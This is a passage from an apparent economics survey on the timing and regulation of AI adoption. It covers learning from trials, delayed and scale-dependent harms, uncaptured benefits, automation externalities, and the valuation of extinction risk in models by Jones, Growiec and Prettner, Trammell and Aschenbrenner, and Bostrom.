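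Koh and Sanguanmoo allow much more general patterns of learning. In their model, what a developer knows depends on the largest scale the technology has reached and how much time has passed. Raising either one can only add information. Scale can't fall again, so learning through use risks leaving society with a dangerous technology, while learning through waiting delays the benefits. The model doesn't specify whether ten years at a small scale teach more than one year at a large scale, since each may reveal facts that the other does not.

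In their model, later news can also change the meaning of earlier evidence, which isn't possible with Gans's simple signal. Suppose a company's early trials of a tutoring system show higher test scores. A later study might find that the system had only taught students to pass that test. The early results would then not be reassuring, however many schools had taken part.

In this model, the developer may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if such a developer chooses to go more slowly than the regulator's limit, society is at least as well off on average, and they use this result to support speed limits. Because the developer cares relatively little about the harm, its restraint suggests that waiting is valuable. But the model has only one developer, which learns from its own technology.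 When there are many firms, as in the model of Laiho and colleagues, each may hold back only because it is waiting for another firm to run the trial.

Firms may also not want to share what they learn about the danger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) considers two laboratories in a race. One has tested its system and can publish proof of a dangerous capability. Such capabilities are more common in systems that have reached a technical milestone, so the warning also gives the rival reason to think the first laboratory is ahead. If catching up is still possible, the rival may respond by speeding up. Suppose that a quarter of all systems have a dangerous capability, and that 60 percent of these have reached the milestone, compared with 20 percent of the others. The warning then raises the rival's estimate of the probability that the first laboratory has reached the milestone from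 30 to 60 percent. Gans, Keller and Rady, and Laiho and colleagues all assume that bad news is public, and none of them allows for this reaction.

Learning by waiting also requires somebody to do the research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a pause in building stronger models during which safety research can continue. Its calibration assumes that a year of this research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The research may also become more productive as models improve, as in Gan's model, and a pause would delay that gain.

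### Harms that take a long time to appear

Some harms would become visible only after years of use, such as a gradual loss of skills among people who rely on a machine. A long delay weakens the argument for adopting in order to learn, even if adoption is fully reversible. Suppose that b is 1 and d is 4 in every year, that the discount rate is 4 percent, and that full adoption exposes any harm after a fixed number of years. The highest belief at which the planner should adopt everywhere is then

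| Years of use before the harm shows | Highest belief that justifies full adoption |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 30 | 32% |
| 50 | 28% |

Without any learning, the limit would be 25 percent. A one-year trial is worth running even if the technology is probably harmful, because the years of benefit that may follow far outweigh one year of damage. A 50-year trial hardly differs from adopting the technology without learning whether it is harmful.

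A delay before harm appears also makes years without a disaster misleading. With a hazard rate of 0.05, 15 such years would lower a belief of 20 percent to 10.6 percent. If the harm cannot appear during the first 15 years, the belief should still be 20 percent. Rapid growth makes this worse because most users are then recent. If use doubles every two years, there are 32 times as many users by the time the first ones have ten years' experience. Laiho and colleagues describe a model by Matti Liski and François Salanié in which a growing stock triggers a catastrophe after it passes an unknown threshold, but only after a random delay. A decision-maker who keeps expanding until something goes wrong may have passed the threshold long before.

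It is often sensible to let a small group use the technology early and have researchers follow them for a long time. If the harm depends on years of use and not on the number of users, researchers will find it little sooner with a thousand schools than with fifty, so the rest of the economy can wait for the results. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* likewise recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while the damage can still be limited. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) give beta testing a similar role, with the regulator deciding after the test whether to allow a public release.

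### Harms that appear only at large scale

Small trials miss harms that depend on how many others use the technology. A few students with an AI tutor may do well, even if schools would lose the ability to assess anyone once every student had one. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm whose short-term effects look harmless, but that changes behavior more broadly once the company deploys it.

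In the half-adoption example, the chance of exposing the harm equaled the level of adoption. If it is instead the square of that level, a trial in a tenth of the economy has only a 1 percent chance of exposing it. The best irreversible trial grows from a half to two thirds of the economy, but its value falls by about 40 percent. If the harm shows only when at least 90 percent of the economy has adopted, the trial must be that large, and a warning can protect only the remaining tenth. The planner should then run the trial only at beliefs up to about 26 percent, barely above the level at which the technology would break even anyway, so learning provides almost no reason to adopt. At a belief of 25 percent, even a laboratory with just over a 10 percent chance of exposing the harm would be worth more than the trial.

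Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that a similar pattern is the worst case for a regulator who relies on a simple tax on research and development. The developer learns nothing at first. After that, bad news can arrive at any time, at a rate that leaves the developer just willing to continue until it does. By the time bad news arrives, the technology has already grown, and the developer had no reason to stop earlier.

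The hardest harms to discover are those that appear only after a technology has been used widely for a long time. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 model allows for a side effect that neither a long small-scale trial nor a short large-scale one would reveal, even if researchers combined the results. They judge that the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments now seems premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. The three years between the call and their paper are good evidence about harms that appear quickly at the scale AI had reached, but much weaker evidence about harms that would take a decade of widespread use to emerge.

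## Benefits that adopters do not capture

Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's equilibrium never adopt too late, partly because each firm in the model receives its sector's whole output as profit. Real adopters also create value for customers, suppliers and firms that copy them. They also give others evidence about a technology's dangers, which is why Gans often favors faster adoption. Many economists who study general-purpose technologies argue that markets develop and adopt them too slowly even when there is no danger to learn about.

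### Why inventors and users both invest too little

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) set out the standard argument in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. In their model, one sector invents and improves the technology, and many other sectors use it. A sector that buys the technology gains little unless it also invests in its own applications, as a hospital does when it builds a system for reading scans.

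Better technology raises the return on developing applications, and better applications raise demand for the technology and so the return on improving it. But the inventor can't charge users the full value of an improvement, and users can't charge the inventor for the demand they create. Each side therefore invests too little, which lowers the other side's return and leads it to invest even less.

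A simplified version with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. One inventor serves ten sectors. Let z be the quality of its technology and T the amount each sector invests in applications. The value created in each sector is z + T + zT/2, where the last term is zero unless both the inventor and the sector invest. Quality costs the inventor z²/2 for each sector it serves, and applications cost each sector T²/2.

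| Who receives the value | Quality z | Applications T | Net value per sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner counts all of it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inventor and users get half each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| The inventor gets all of it | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

When each side gets half the value, it invests only a third of the planner's amount. Without the zT term it would invest half, so the link between the two sides makes the shortfall worse. Raising the price of the technology doesn't help, because it only shifts value from users to the inventor. If the inventor got everything, users would stop investing in applications and the net value would fall by more than half.

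The sectors that use the technology also benefit from one another's investment. If banks invest slightly more in applications, the inventor gets half of the extra value and improves the technology a little in response. That improvement gives the other nine sectors benefits worth another 11 percent of the extra value, for which banks receive no payment.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if inventors and users deal with each other only through ordinary market transactions, innovation on both sides will be "too little, too late". Innovation is slower still if each side has trouble forecasting the other's progress. Their argument concerns how much firms invest in making a technology useful, which is not quite the same as when they start using it. A bank that buys a chatbot subscription and changes nothing else has adopted the technology but contributed very little to making it useful.

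Economists call such investment in applications co-invention. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin (2025), in *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, distinguish small improvements to an existing business from new products and services. The new products and services rarely succeed, but in total they create the most value. If others can easily copy the successes, firms have too little reason to attempt this kind of co-invention.

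### The cost of going first

Adopters must often reorganize work before a new technology pays off. McElheran et al. (2025) found that US manufacturers suffered early losses after adopting industrial AI. At older plants, about a third of these losses came from abandoning structured production-management practices. Among plants that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster.

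Later adopters can avoid some of these costs by copying what worked. Suppose reorganization is worth 10 to each of 20 hospitals. It costs the first hospital 8, but the others only 3 because they can see how the first one did it. The first hospital gains 2, while one that follows a year later gains 7, or 6.7 after discounting, so every hospital would rather follow than go first. The first hospital's work saves the other 19 a total of 95, but it receives none of those savings.

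*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of AI in US banking, suggests that early adopters reduce costs for followers by developing standard software interfaces and data protocols, training specialists whom other banks can hire, and giving vendors a reason to improve their products and cut prices.

But some of what a firm learns is useful only to that firm. *Self-Discovery in Real Investment Decisions* (Pirinsky and Tseng, 2026) models firms that don't know whether their own skills suit a new technology. A firm can find out only by investing, and other firms learn nothing about themselves from its failure, so they have no reason to wait for others to go first. In the model, many firms invest early and many then fail, as in the British railway boom of the 1840s, even though every firm is rational and no benefits spill over.

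Adopters may also keep much of the value they create. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces productivity gains from AI to organization capital, durable knowledge specific to one firm. A summary by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business reports that among US public firms, those with a one-standard-deviation larger increase in AI investment saw productivity grow about one percentage point faster per year from 2018 to 2024. Rivals can't easily copy knowledge embedded in a firm's data and routines, although employees can take some of it when they leave.

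### Profits taken from rivals

Adoption can also be too fast because part of a firm's gain is another firm's loss. If a bank earns 10 by adopting a technology and 6 of that comes from customers who would otherwise have used an equally good rival, society gains only 4. The bank will adopt at any cost below 10, even though society loses on net if the cost is above 4.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a less direct way adopters hurt rivals. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the whole saving, but those workers then spend less at every firm in the sector. With N equal firms, each bears only 1/N of the lost revenue it causes.

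In their illustration, AI performs a task for 30 percent of a worker's wage, so the firm saves 70 percent. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their income, and workers spend half their income in the sector, so each lost job reduces the sector's revenue by 35 percent of a wage. The share of tasks that a firm automates is

(saving per task − lost revenue per task / N) / k,

where k measures how quickly integration costs rise. With k equal to one wage, the formula gives these results.

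| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 10 | 67% |
| Very many | 70% |

A monopolist bears all the lost revenue and chooses the level of automation that maximizes the sector's total profits. Competitive firms automate up to twice as much, even if they all foresee the result. Better AI widens the gap because each firm expects to take market share from the others, but those gains cancel out when all of them automate.

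The size of this loss is doubtful. In the basic model, automation leaves output unchanged, and weaker demand lowers its price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count the fall in money profits and wages but not the buyers' gain from the lower price. Their model is therefore weaker evidence that society as a whole loses than that competing firms may automate more than is good for their joint profits.

### Adding uncaptured benefits to the risk model

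Adding one number per sector to Acemoglu and Lensman's model is enough to account for both benefits to others and profits taken from rivals. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from their paper.

Let sector i's use of the new technology create benefits of s_i Q_N a year that its firm does not capture, net of any profits the firm takes from rivals. These benefits continue after a disaster if the sector is stuck with the technology. Assume also that α_i + s_i is no larger than δ_i, so that the planner still withdraws the technology after a disaster wherever possible. The planner should then adopt when

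(α_i + s_i)Q_N − Q_O > μλη_i [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ_i − α_i − s_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ].

The firm's rule has no s_i and has γ_i in place of δ_i. A charge on use leads the firm to the planner's choice if it equals the difference between the two rules:

τ_i = μλη_i (δ_i − γ_i − s_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) − s_i Q_N.

The first term is the expected harm that the firm ignores, minus the benefits that would continue alongside that harm. The second is the current benefit that the firm ignores. Only the first term depends on the belief that the technology is dangerous. That belief weakens as years pass without a disaster, so the charge falls and can turn into a subsidy.

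Take a sector with social damages of 4, private damages of 2 and uncaptured benefits of 0.2, with growth of 2.6 percent and the other baseline values. The charge reaches zero when

μ = s(ρ − g_N)/[λη(δ − γ − s)] = 0.0028/0.045 = 6.2 percent,

which happens between years 26 and 27.

| Years without disaster | Belief | Charge, as a share of the sector's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 44% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 22% |
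| 20 | 8.4% | 7% |
| 30 | 5.3% | −3% |
| 40 | 3.3% | −9% |

The early charges would have no effect in this sector, despite looking heavy, because the firm would not adopt before year 29 even without them. The subsidy brings adoption forward by only about a year, to the planner's preferred date of year 28. The next table varies only the uncaptured benefit.

| Uncaptured benefit s | Charge becomes a subsidy | Planner adopts | Firm adopts without policy |
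|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (profits taken from rivals) | Never | Year 47 | Year 29 |
| 0 | Never | Year 40 | Year 29 |
| 0.05 | Year 57 | Year 36 | Year 29 |
| 0.1 | Year 42 | Year 33 | Year 29 |
| 0.2 | Year 27 | Year 28 | Year 29 |
| 0.4 | Year 9 | Year 19 | Year 29 |

The firm ignores half of the damage in every row, yet it may adopt 18 years too early or 10 years too late. It adopts at the right time if the uncaptured benefit is about 18 percent of the sector's output. Small benefits affect the timing this much because they are certain to arrive every year, while the disaster is unlikely.

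Uncaptured benefits can also change the order of adoption. When s is 0.2, the planner adopts in this sector about three years before the bank from the earlier example, which has damages of only 2.33 but creates no benefits for others.

The formula no longer holds if α_i + s_i is larger than δ_i. The planner would then want to use the technology again once it had improved enough, even after a disaster, as in the small-damages case in Acemoglu and Lensman's appendix. A sector that had gone back to the old technology could therefore also get the later gains. The formula treats those gains as available only to a stuck sector, so it would understate the loss from being stuck and set the charge too low.

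### Evidence that other firms benefit

The most detailed evidence comes from hiring. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) uses 460 million job records to follow AI specialists between employers from 2010 to 2023. For each of 3,502 US public firms, it measures the share of AI specialists at the companies from which the firm had recently hired such specialists. Doubling that share was associated with about 0.35 percent higher sales, holding the firm's own capital, materials and labor constant.

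Wang and colleagues describe this as two to three times the spillover from ordinary information technology, but only relative to the number of specialists. The unadjusted effect is smaller. They compare firms within the same industry instead of following each firm's changes over time, so well-run firms that are good at hiring could produce the same pattern. To address this, they use differences in how strictly US states enforce agreements that bar employees from joining competitors, and the effect remains positive. Part of the benefit may still go to the specialists through higher pay rather than to their new employers.

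They also report that the gains come mainly from hiring at firms with flat hierarchies. They measure flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, with a maximum of 12 levels. Very large firms therefore tend to count as flat, so the result may partly reflect firm size.

*The Innovation Tax* reports much larger spillovers. Across 809 US financial institutions, it attributes over 80 percent of AI's total productivity effect to adoption by other institutions, and finds that the gains from shared knowledge outweigh the profits taken from rivals. But closely linked banks often face the same conditions and may adopt at the same time for the same reasons, which can look like a spillover.

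These two studies would lead to opposite policies in the illustration above. If spillovers are four times the adopter's own gain, as the banking result implies, s would be about 0.6 around year 29, and a benefit of that size would justify a subsidy from the start. The hiring result implies a much smaller benefit, since even a hundredfold increase in the AI share of a firm's hiring sources would be associated with only 2.3 percent higher sales. If s were 0.02, the firm would still adopt about nine years too early. But hiring is only one channel, so s could be well above 0.02.

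Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, but so far they have measured planned investment. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, surveyed 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries and told a random half how many similar firms had invested in AI. Most had underestimated the number. The informed firms planned to devote 10.1 percent of their investment to AI, and the others 8.3 percent. For each additional percentage point of domestic peers that a firm expected to invest, it raised its own planned share by 0.57 points. Expected investment by foreign peers had no clear effect.

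Firms might respond because they take their peers' choices as evidence that AI is useful, which would benefit them, or because they fear losing customers, which would harm them. Baumann and colleagues find a stronger response in less concentrated domestic markets, which fits the fear of competition, but they cannot fully separate the two explanations. In a similar experiment with about 3,000 firms in a Bank of Italy survey, Cullen (2025) found that the information raised planned use of robots but had no significant effect on planned use of AI.

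Direct evidence on profits taken from rivals is scarcer. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes a good test, checking whether firms with little exposure to AI do worse when rivals in the same industry and province have more, but has so far applied its methods only to simulated firms. Large surveys don't fill the gap because they ask executives about their own companies, not about their customers' gains or their rivals' losses. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), for example, nine in ten of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries reported no effect of AI on their own firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

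## Disasters that kill: how the planner's answer changes

Acemoglu and Lensman measure a disaster's damage in lost output. This is a reasonable way to value fraud or disinformation, but not a disaster that kills people. Human extinction would leave every sector producing nothing. A stuck sector with damages of 1, the lowest value in the baseline, also produces nothing, net of the harm it does. Counted only as lost output, extinction would therefore be about as bad as the mildest disaster in the model.

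Lost output is an incomplete measure of the harm from a disaster that kills people. A household that loses income in one sector can make up for it with gains in another, but no amount of consumption can compensate the dead. The model also treats welfare as linear in output, so an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich household as to a poor one. If extra consumption is worth less to the rich, then growth adds less to the welfare of a society that is already well off, but a disaster could still kill just as many people.

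### Risk aversion and the value of a life

Relative risk aversion, R, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if R is 1, a quarter as much if R is 2, and an eighth as much if R is 3. A risk-neutral planner has an R of zero. The usual formula for the utility of consuming c is

u(c) = k + c^(1−R)/(1 − R),

or k + log c when R is 1. The constant k sets the value of being alive, with the utility of death fixed at zero. If R is 1 or less, utility can grow without limit. If R is above 1, it can never exceed k.

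Economists choose k to match the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use roughly this figure. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) spreads the $10 million over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000, about six times average US consumption of $40,000 a year.

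When R is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, this value of life gives u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited consumption would raise it by only a sixth.

### When to stop a dangerous technology

Jones (2024, *American Economic Review: Insights*) asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a chance h of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−hT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors then consume the same amount forever.

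The planner chooses T to maximize e^(−hT)u(c). Let v(c) be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, which is u(c)/[c·u′(c)]. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

h·v(c) < g.

With growth of 10 percent and a 1 percent chance of extinction, another year of AI initially raises consumption by 10 percent, while the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent, so the planner starts using AI. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and the planner stops when that value, v, reaches 10.

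| Relative risk aversion | Years of use | Final consumption, relative to today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

A risk-neutral planner would never stop using AI. With linear utility, a year of life is always worth just one year of consumption, so each further year of AI would bring a gain of 10 percent and a loss of 1 percent, even after survival had become very unlikely.

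At an extinction risk of 2 percent a year, the initial cost is 12 percent of consumption, so the planner should not start using the technology at any of the three values of R in the table. The planner should start only if the risk is below 1.67 percent a year. Jones calls his two risk values "completely made up", and the answer depends heavily on which one is used. Under log utility (R = 1), the planner uses the technology for 40 years at a risk of 1 percent and never at 2 percent. In Acemoglu and Lensman's baseline, the chance of disaster also starts at 1 percent a year, but it falls as the planner learns. Jones's planner does not learn, and cannot spend money on safety or wait for the technology to become less dangerous.

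### If the technology also lengthens lives

In a second version of the model, AI is a single gamble that either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. In a more extreme case, a successful AI makes consumption infinite at once. Jones also considers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept.

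| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When R is 2 or 3, infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than growth of 10 percent, because utility is already near its ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk, because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, do not lose their value as people grow richer. Jones discounts future welfare at 1 percent a year plus a death rate of 1 percent, so halving the death rate cuts the total discount from 2 to 1.5 percent. This makes a constant stream of welfare a third more valuable, which by itself justifies a 25 percent chance of losing everything.

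This result depends on the AI delivering longer lives, and on society having no safer way to get them. If slower medical research could halve the death rate a few decades later than AI would, the gamble would only bring that benefit forward by those decades.

### Much smaller acceptable risks

Growiec and Prettner (2026) make a similar comparison in *The Economics of p(doom)* but reach far more cautious conclusions. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction.) In their model, an AI that takes over all major decisions raises growth from 1.75 percent to between 5 and 40 percent a year, but its goals may conflict with human survival. They calculate the chance of immediate extinction at which the planner is indifferent between building such an AI and not building it.

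The next table uses their 3 percent discount rate. The second column gives the value of a year of life implied by their published figures, and the last column uses Jones's value of six years of consumption instead.

| Relative risk aversion | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk, 10% growth | Acceptable risk, 30% growth | Acceptable risk, 30% growth, Jones's value of life |
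|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 20% | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.18% | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.0009% | 0.0012% | 8% |

(One passage of the paper mistakenly gives 0.0028 percent instead of 0.28 percent.) If R is 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in both growth cases, because endless rapid growth has infinite value.

The extreme caution at higher values of R comes mostly from the implied value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. When R is 2, an average person would then give up almost everything to avoid a tiny risk of death, and people plainly do not behave this way. With Jones's value of life, the acceptable risk is thousands of times larger. It is still much lower than under log utility, so risk aversion remains important,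 but the figure of 0.28 percent no longer holds.

Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that comes later, which Jones's models leave out. With R at 1.5 and 30 percent growth, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. Under log utility, 42 years would be enough. If the danger instead kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner with R at 1.5 would never build the AI.

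They then ask how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk. With log utility and 30 percent growth, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. An economy growing that fast would regain its original level of consumption in seven years, so the sacrifice is less drastic than it sounds. With ordinary growth, the same sacrifice would mean a century or more of poverty.

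### Why faster growth can lower the total risk

Jones compares a risky technology with a safe alternative, as do Growiec and Prettner. But stopping technological progress may not be safe either, because existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, may already be capable of destroying the world. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this point in *Existential Risk and Growth* to argue that faster technological progress often makes long-term survival more likely.

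In their simplest model, the annual risk depends only on the level of technology, A. The total risk over time, which determines the probability of survival, is

∫ h(A)/(dA/dt) dA.

Faster progress (a higher dA/dt) means society spends less time at each dangerous level. Suppose a society must pass through a stage with an annual extinction risk of 0.5 percent. The chance of extinction is 18 percent if this takes 40 years and 10 percent if it takes 20. If progress stops partway through, the risk continues every year and extinction eventually becomes certain.

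This argument works only if later technology is safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect that. A planner can give up some consumption to reduce risk, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying to detect pandemics. In their numerical example, the risk is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the share of potential output that people consume. If technology doubles and the planner keeps consumption constant by halving that share, the risk falls by half. As people grow richer, they value further consumption less, so the planner devotes more of the economy's capacity to safety.

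The annual risk therefore first rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution in developing economies. Humanity can survive in the long run only if R is above 1, because otherwise the planner never becomes willing to give up consumption fast enough.

In the example, with an R of 1.5 and a current risk of 0.1 percent a year, the risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. Faster growth is safer here, but modest direct spending on safety could easily do more.

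This is compatible with Acemoglu and Lensman's result that faster progress can call for slower adoption, because a society could develop a technology quickly and use it cautiously. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask a different question, how fast technology should advance, and their planner also restricts its use more as it becomes more powerful.

The argument weakens if the danger comes from developing new technologies, as with the step hazard in Gan's model. In Jones's first model, every increase in consumption carries the same risk however quickly it happens, so speed makes no difference. If doing many dangerous experiments at once is worse than doing them one after another, faster progress can raise the total risk.

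A simple calculation combines the two kinds of danger. Let s be the pace of progress, with today's pace equal to 1. Existing technology creates an annual risk of a, and new development adds bs². Reaching a given level of technology takes a time proportional to 1/s, so the total risk is proportional to

a/s + bs,

which is lowest when s = √(a/b). If existing technology is four times as dangerous as new development at today's pace, progress should be twice as fast. If new development is four times as dangerous, progress should be half as fast. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest pace is typically positive and may well be high, provided that some risky technology already exists. A safest pace above zero can still be far below the current one.

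Progress can also raise the risk if safety improves with time rather than with technology. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. Faster technological progress outpaces them and makes extinction certain, where slower progress would have left a chance of survival. The example would fit institutions that need decades to learn how to regulate a technology better than safety equipment that engineers can buy once they can afford it.

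Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result also assumes that society chooses its safety policy optimally. In a comment quoted in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that an earlier version of the argument treats that policy as one collective decision for the whole world. Private owners make many of the decisions about AI, and they have different reasons to care about extinction.

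### Owners who would die too

A disaster that kills everyone also kills the owners of the firm that caused it. This gives them a reason for caution that the owners of a polluting factory may lack. But when the firm's owners weigh the risk, they count only their own lives, and perhaps those of their families and friends.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) provides the figures needed to estimate the value of avoiding these deaths. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American. For 330 million Americans, that comes to $33 trillion, compared with annual US output of about $28 trillion. People could not pay this in one year, but it reflects the value of all their remaining years. Spread over two decades, it would be about 6 percent of current output a year.

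Suppose that 1,000 people control a firm and each values their own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the official figure. A 1 percent chance of extinction then costs them $10 billion, or 0.03 percent of the $33 trillion loss to all Americans. They would go ahead with a project that brought them $20 billion, even if it benefited nobody else. By comparison, even the most harmful firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's square-root example bear 45 percent of the damage they cause. No firm could pay $33 trillion in compensation, which limits what legal liability can achieve.

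Great wealth could make owners more careful with their own lives than the average person. When R is 2, someone who consumes ten times as much as the average American values a year of life at 69 times their annual consumption, compared with 6 times for the average person. Such an owner would reject a 1 percent risk of death unless taking it would more than triple their consumption. Under log utility, an increase of about 9 percent would be enough. Owners who expect to multiply their wealth several times could accept the risk in either case.

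Growiec and Prettner suspect that the political leaders and heads of AI companies who would make the decision have exceptionally little aversion to such risks, or feel that competition forces them to gamble. According to the online forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish people who want to survive should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should, because they would lose only the rest of their own lives, while humanity would also lose every later generation.

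The same neglect applies to safety spending. Jones considers a 1 percent chance of extinction over ten years and assumes that money could remove half of it. Spending a full year's output would eliminate half of that removable part. A society that cared only about people alive today should spend 15.8 percent of its output on safety every year for the decade. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys safety worth about $3. Someone who counted less than a third of the lives at stake would therefore spend nothing, and the 1,000 owners count a far smaller share.

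Jones's figures are uncertain. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and in a third of them the best level of spending is zero, mainly because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. The average best level across all the simulations is still 8.1 percent of output. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Jones concludes that AI laboratories impose "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

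### Whether to count future generations

These figures for the United States exclude people not yet born. Adding one future generation the size of today's population raises Jones's estimate of the best level of safety spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of output. Adding all the generations that might ever live could make the loss from extinction almost unlimited.

People who favor counting future generations argue that someone's welfare matters as much in 300 years as today. On this view, a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than ten disasters that each kill a tenth of the population, because only extinction also prevents future generations from existing. Jones's models instead treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, although Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree.

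Others hold that a choice can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that people who never come to exist lose nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only people alive now. All of them will die without a great medical advance, so Bostrom compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

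If every year of life counts equally and success would leave each person with 160 years to live, someone with 40 years left would accept up to a 75 percent chance of death. Someone with 10 years left would accept 94 percent, and someone with 65 years left only 59 percent. Existing people would therefore disagree about how much risk to take, and whoever builds the AI makes the choice for all of them, whereas a surgical patient decides only for themselves.

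In an online version of the paper, Bostrom stresses that it leaves out important considerations, including the perspective of someone who wants to minimize the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Giving more weight to the future can make the planner more or less cautious, depending on the utility function. In Growiec and Prettner's model, with growth of 30 percent, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 percent reduces the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent when R is 1.5. Under log utility, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 45 to 88 percent, because the distant gains from growth also count for more.

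Longer lives can have the same effect. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and an R of 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. This is partly because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

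The dispute affects whether the planner and the owners disagree. In Jones's model, with a 10 percent chance of extinction, an R of 2 and growth of 10 percent, the planner refuses the gamble if lifespans stay the same and accepts it if they double. Owners who count only their own lives may go ahead in both cases, if they are less averse to risk than the planner and expect to gain enough. In the second case their choice would match the planner's, but only by coincidence, because they would be ignoring most of the deaths they risked and most of the extra years of life they might bring.

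## When every adopter adds to one shared danger

In Acemoglu and Lensman's baseline model, a sector that adopts the new technology increases the damage a disaster would do, but not the chance of one. That assumption would fail if every additional user gave attackers another way in, or if wider use funded more dangerous versions. Adoption by one sector would then raise the risk for all the others, including those that kept the old technology.

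Suppose ten sectors can each gain 0.05 a year by adopting. Each adopter adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost 100, split equally among the ten sectors. Each adoption therefore adds 0.1 a year to the total expected loss, which is more than the adopter gains, so the planner would have none of them adopt. But the adopter bears only a tenth of that added loss, or 0.01, so each sector is better off adopting whatever the others do. All ten adopt, and together they gain 0.5 a year and expect to lose 1.0.

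If one sector alone held back, it would give up its gain of 0.05 and reduce its own expected loss only from 0.10 to 0.09. But a company that owned six of the sectors would bear 60 percent of the loss. Each adoption would add 0.06 to its expected loss and bring in 0.05, so it would keep the technology out of all six.

### Bearing one's own harm is no longer enough

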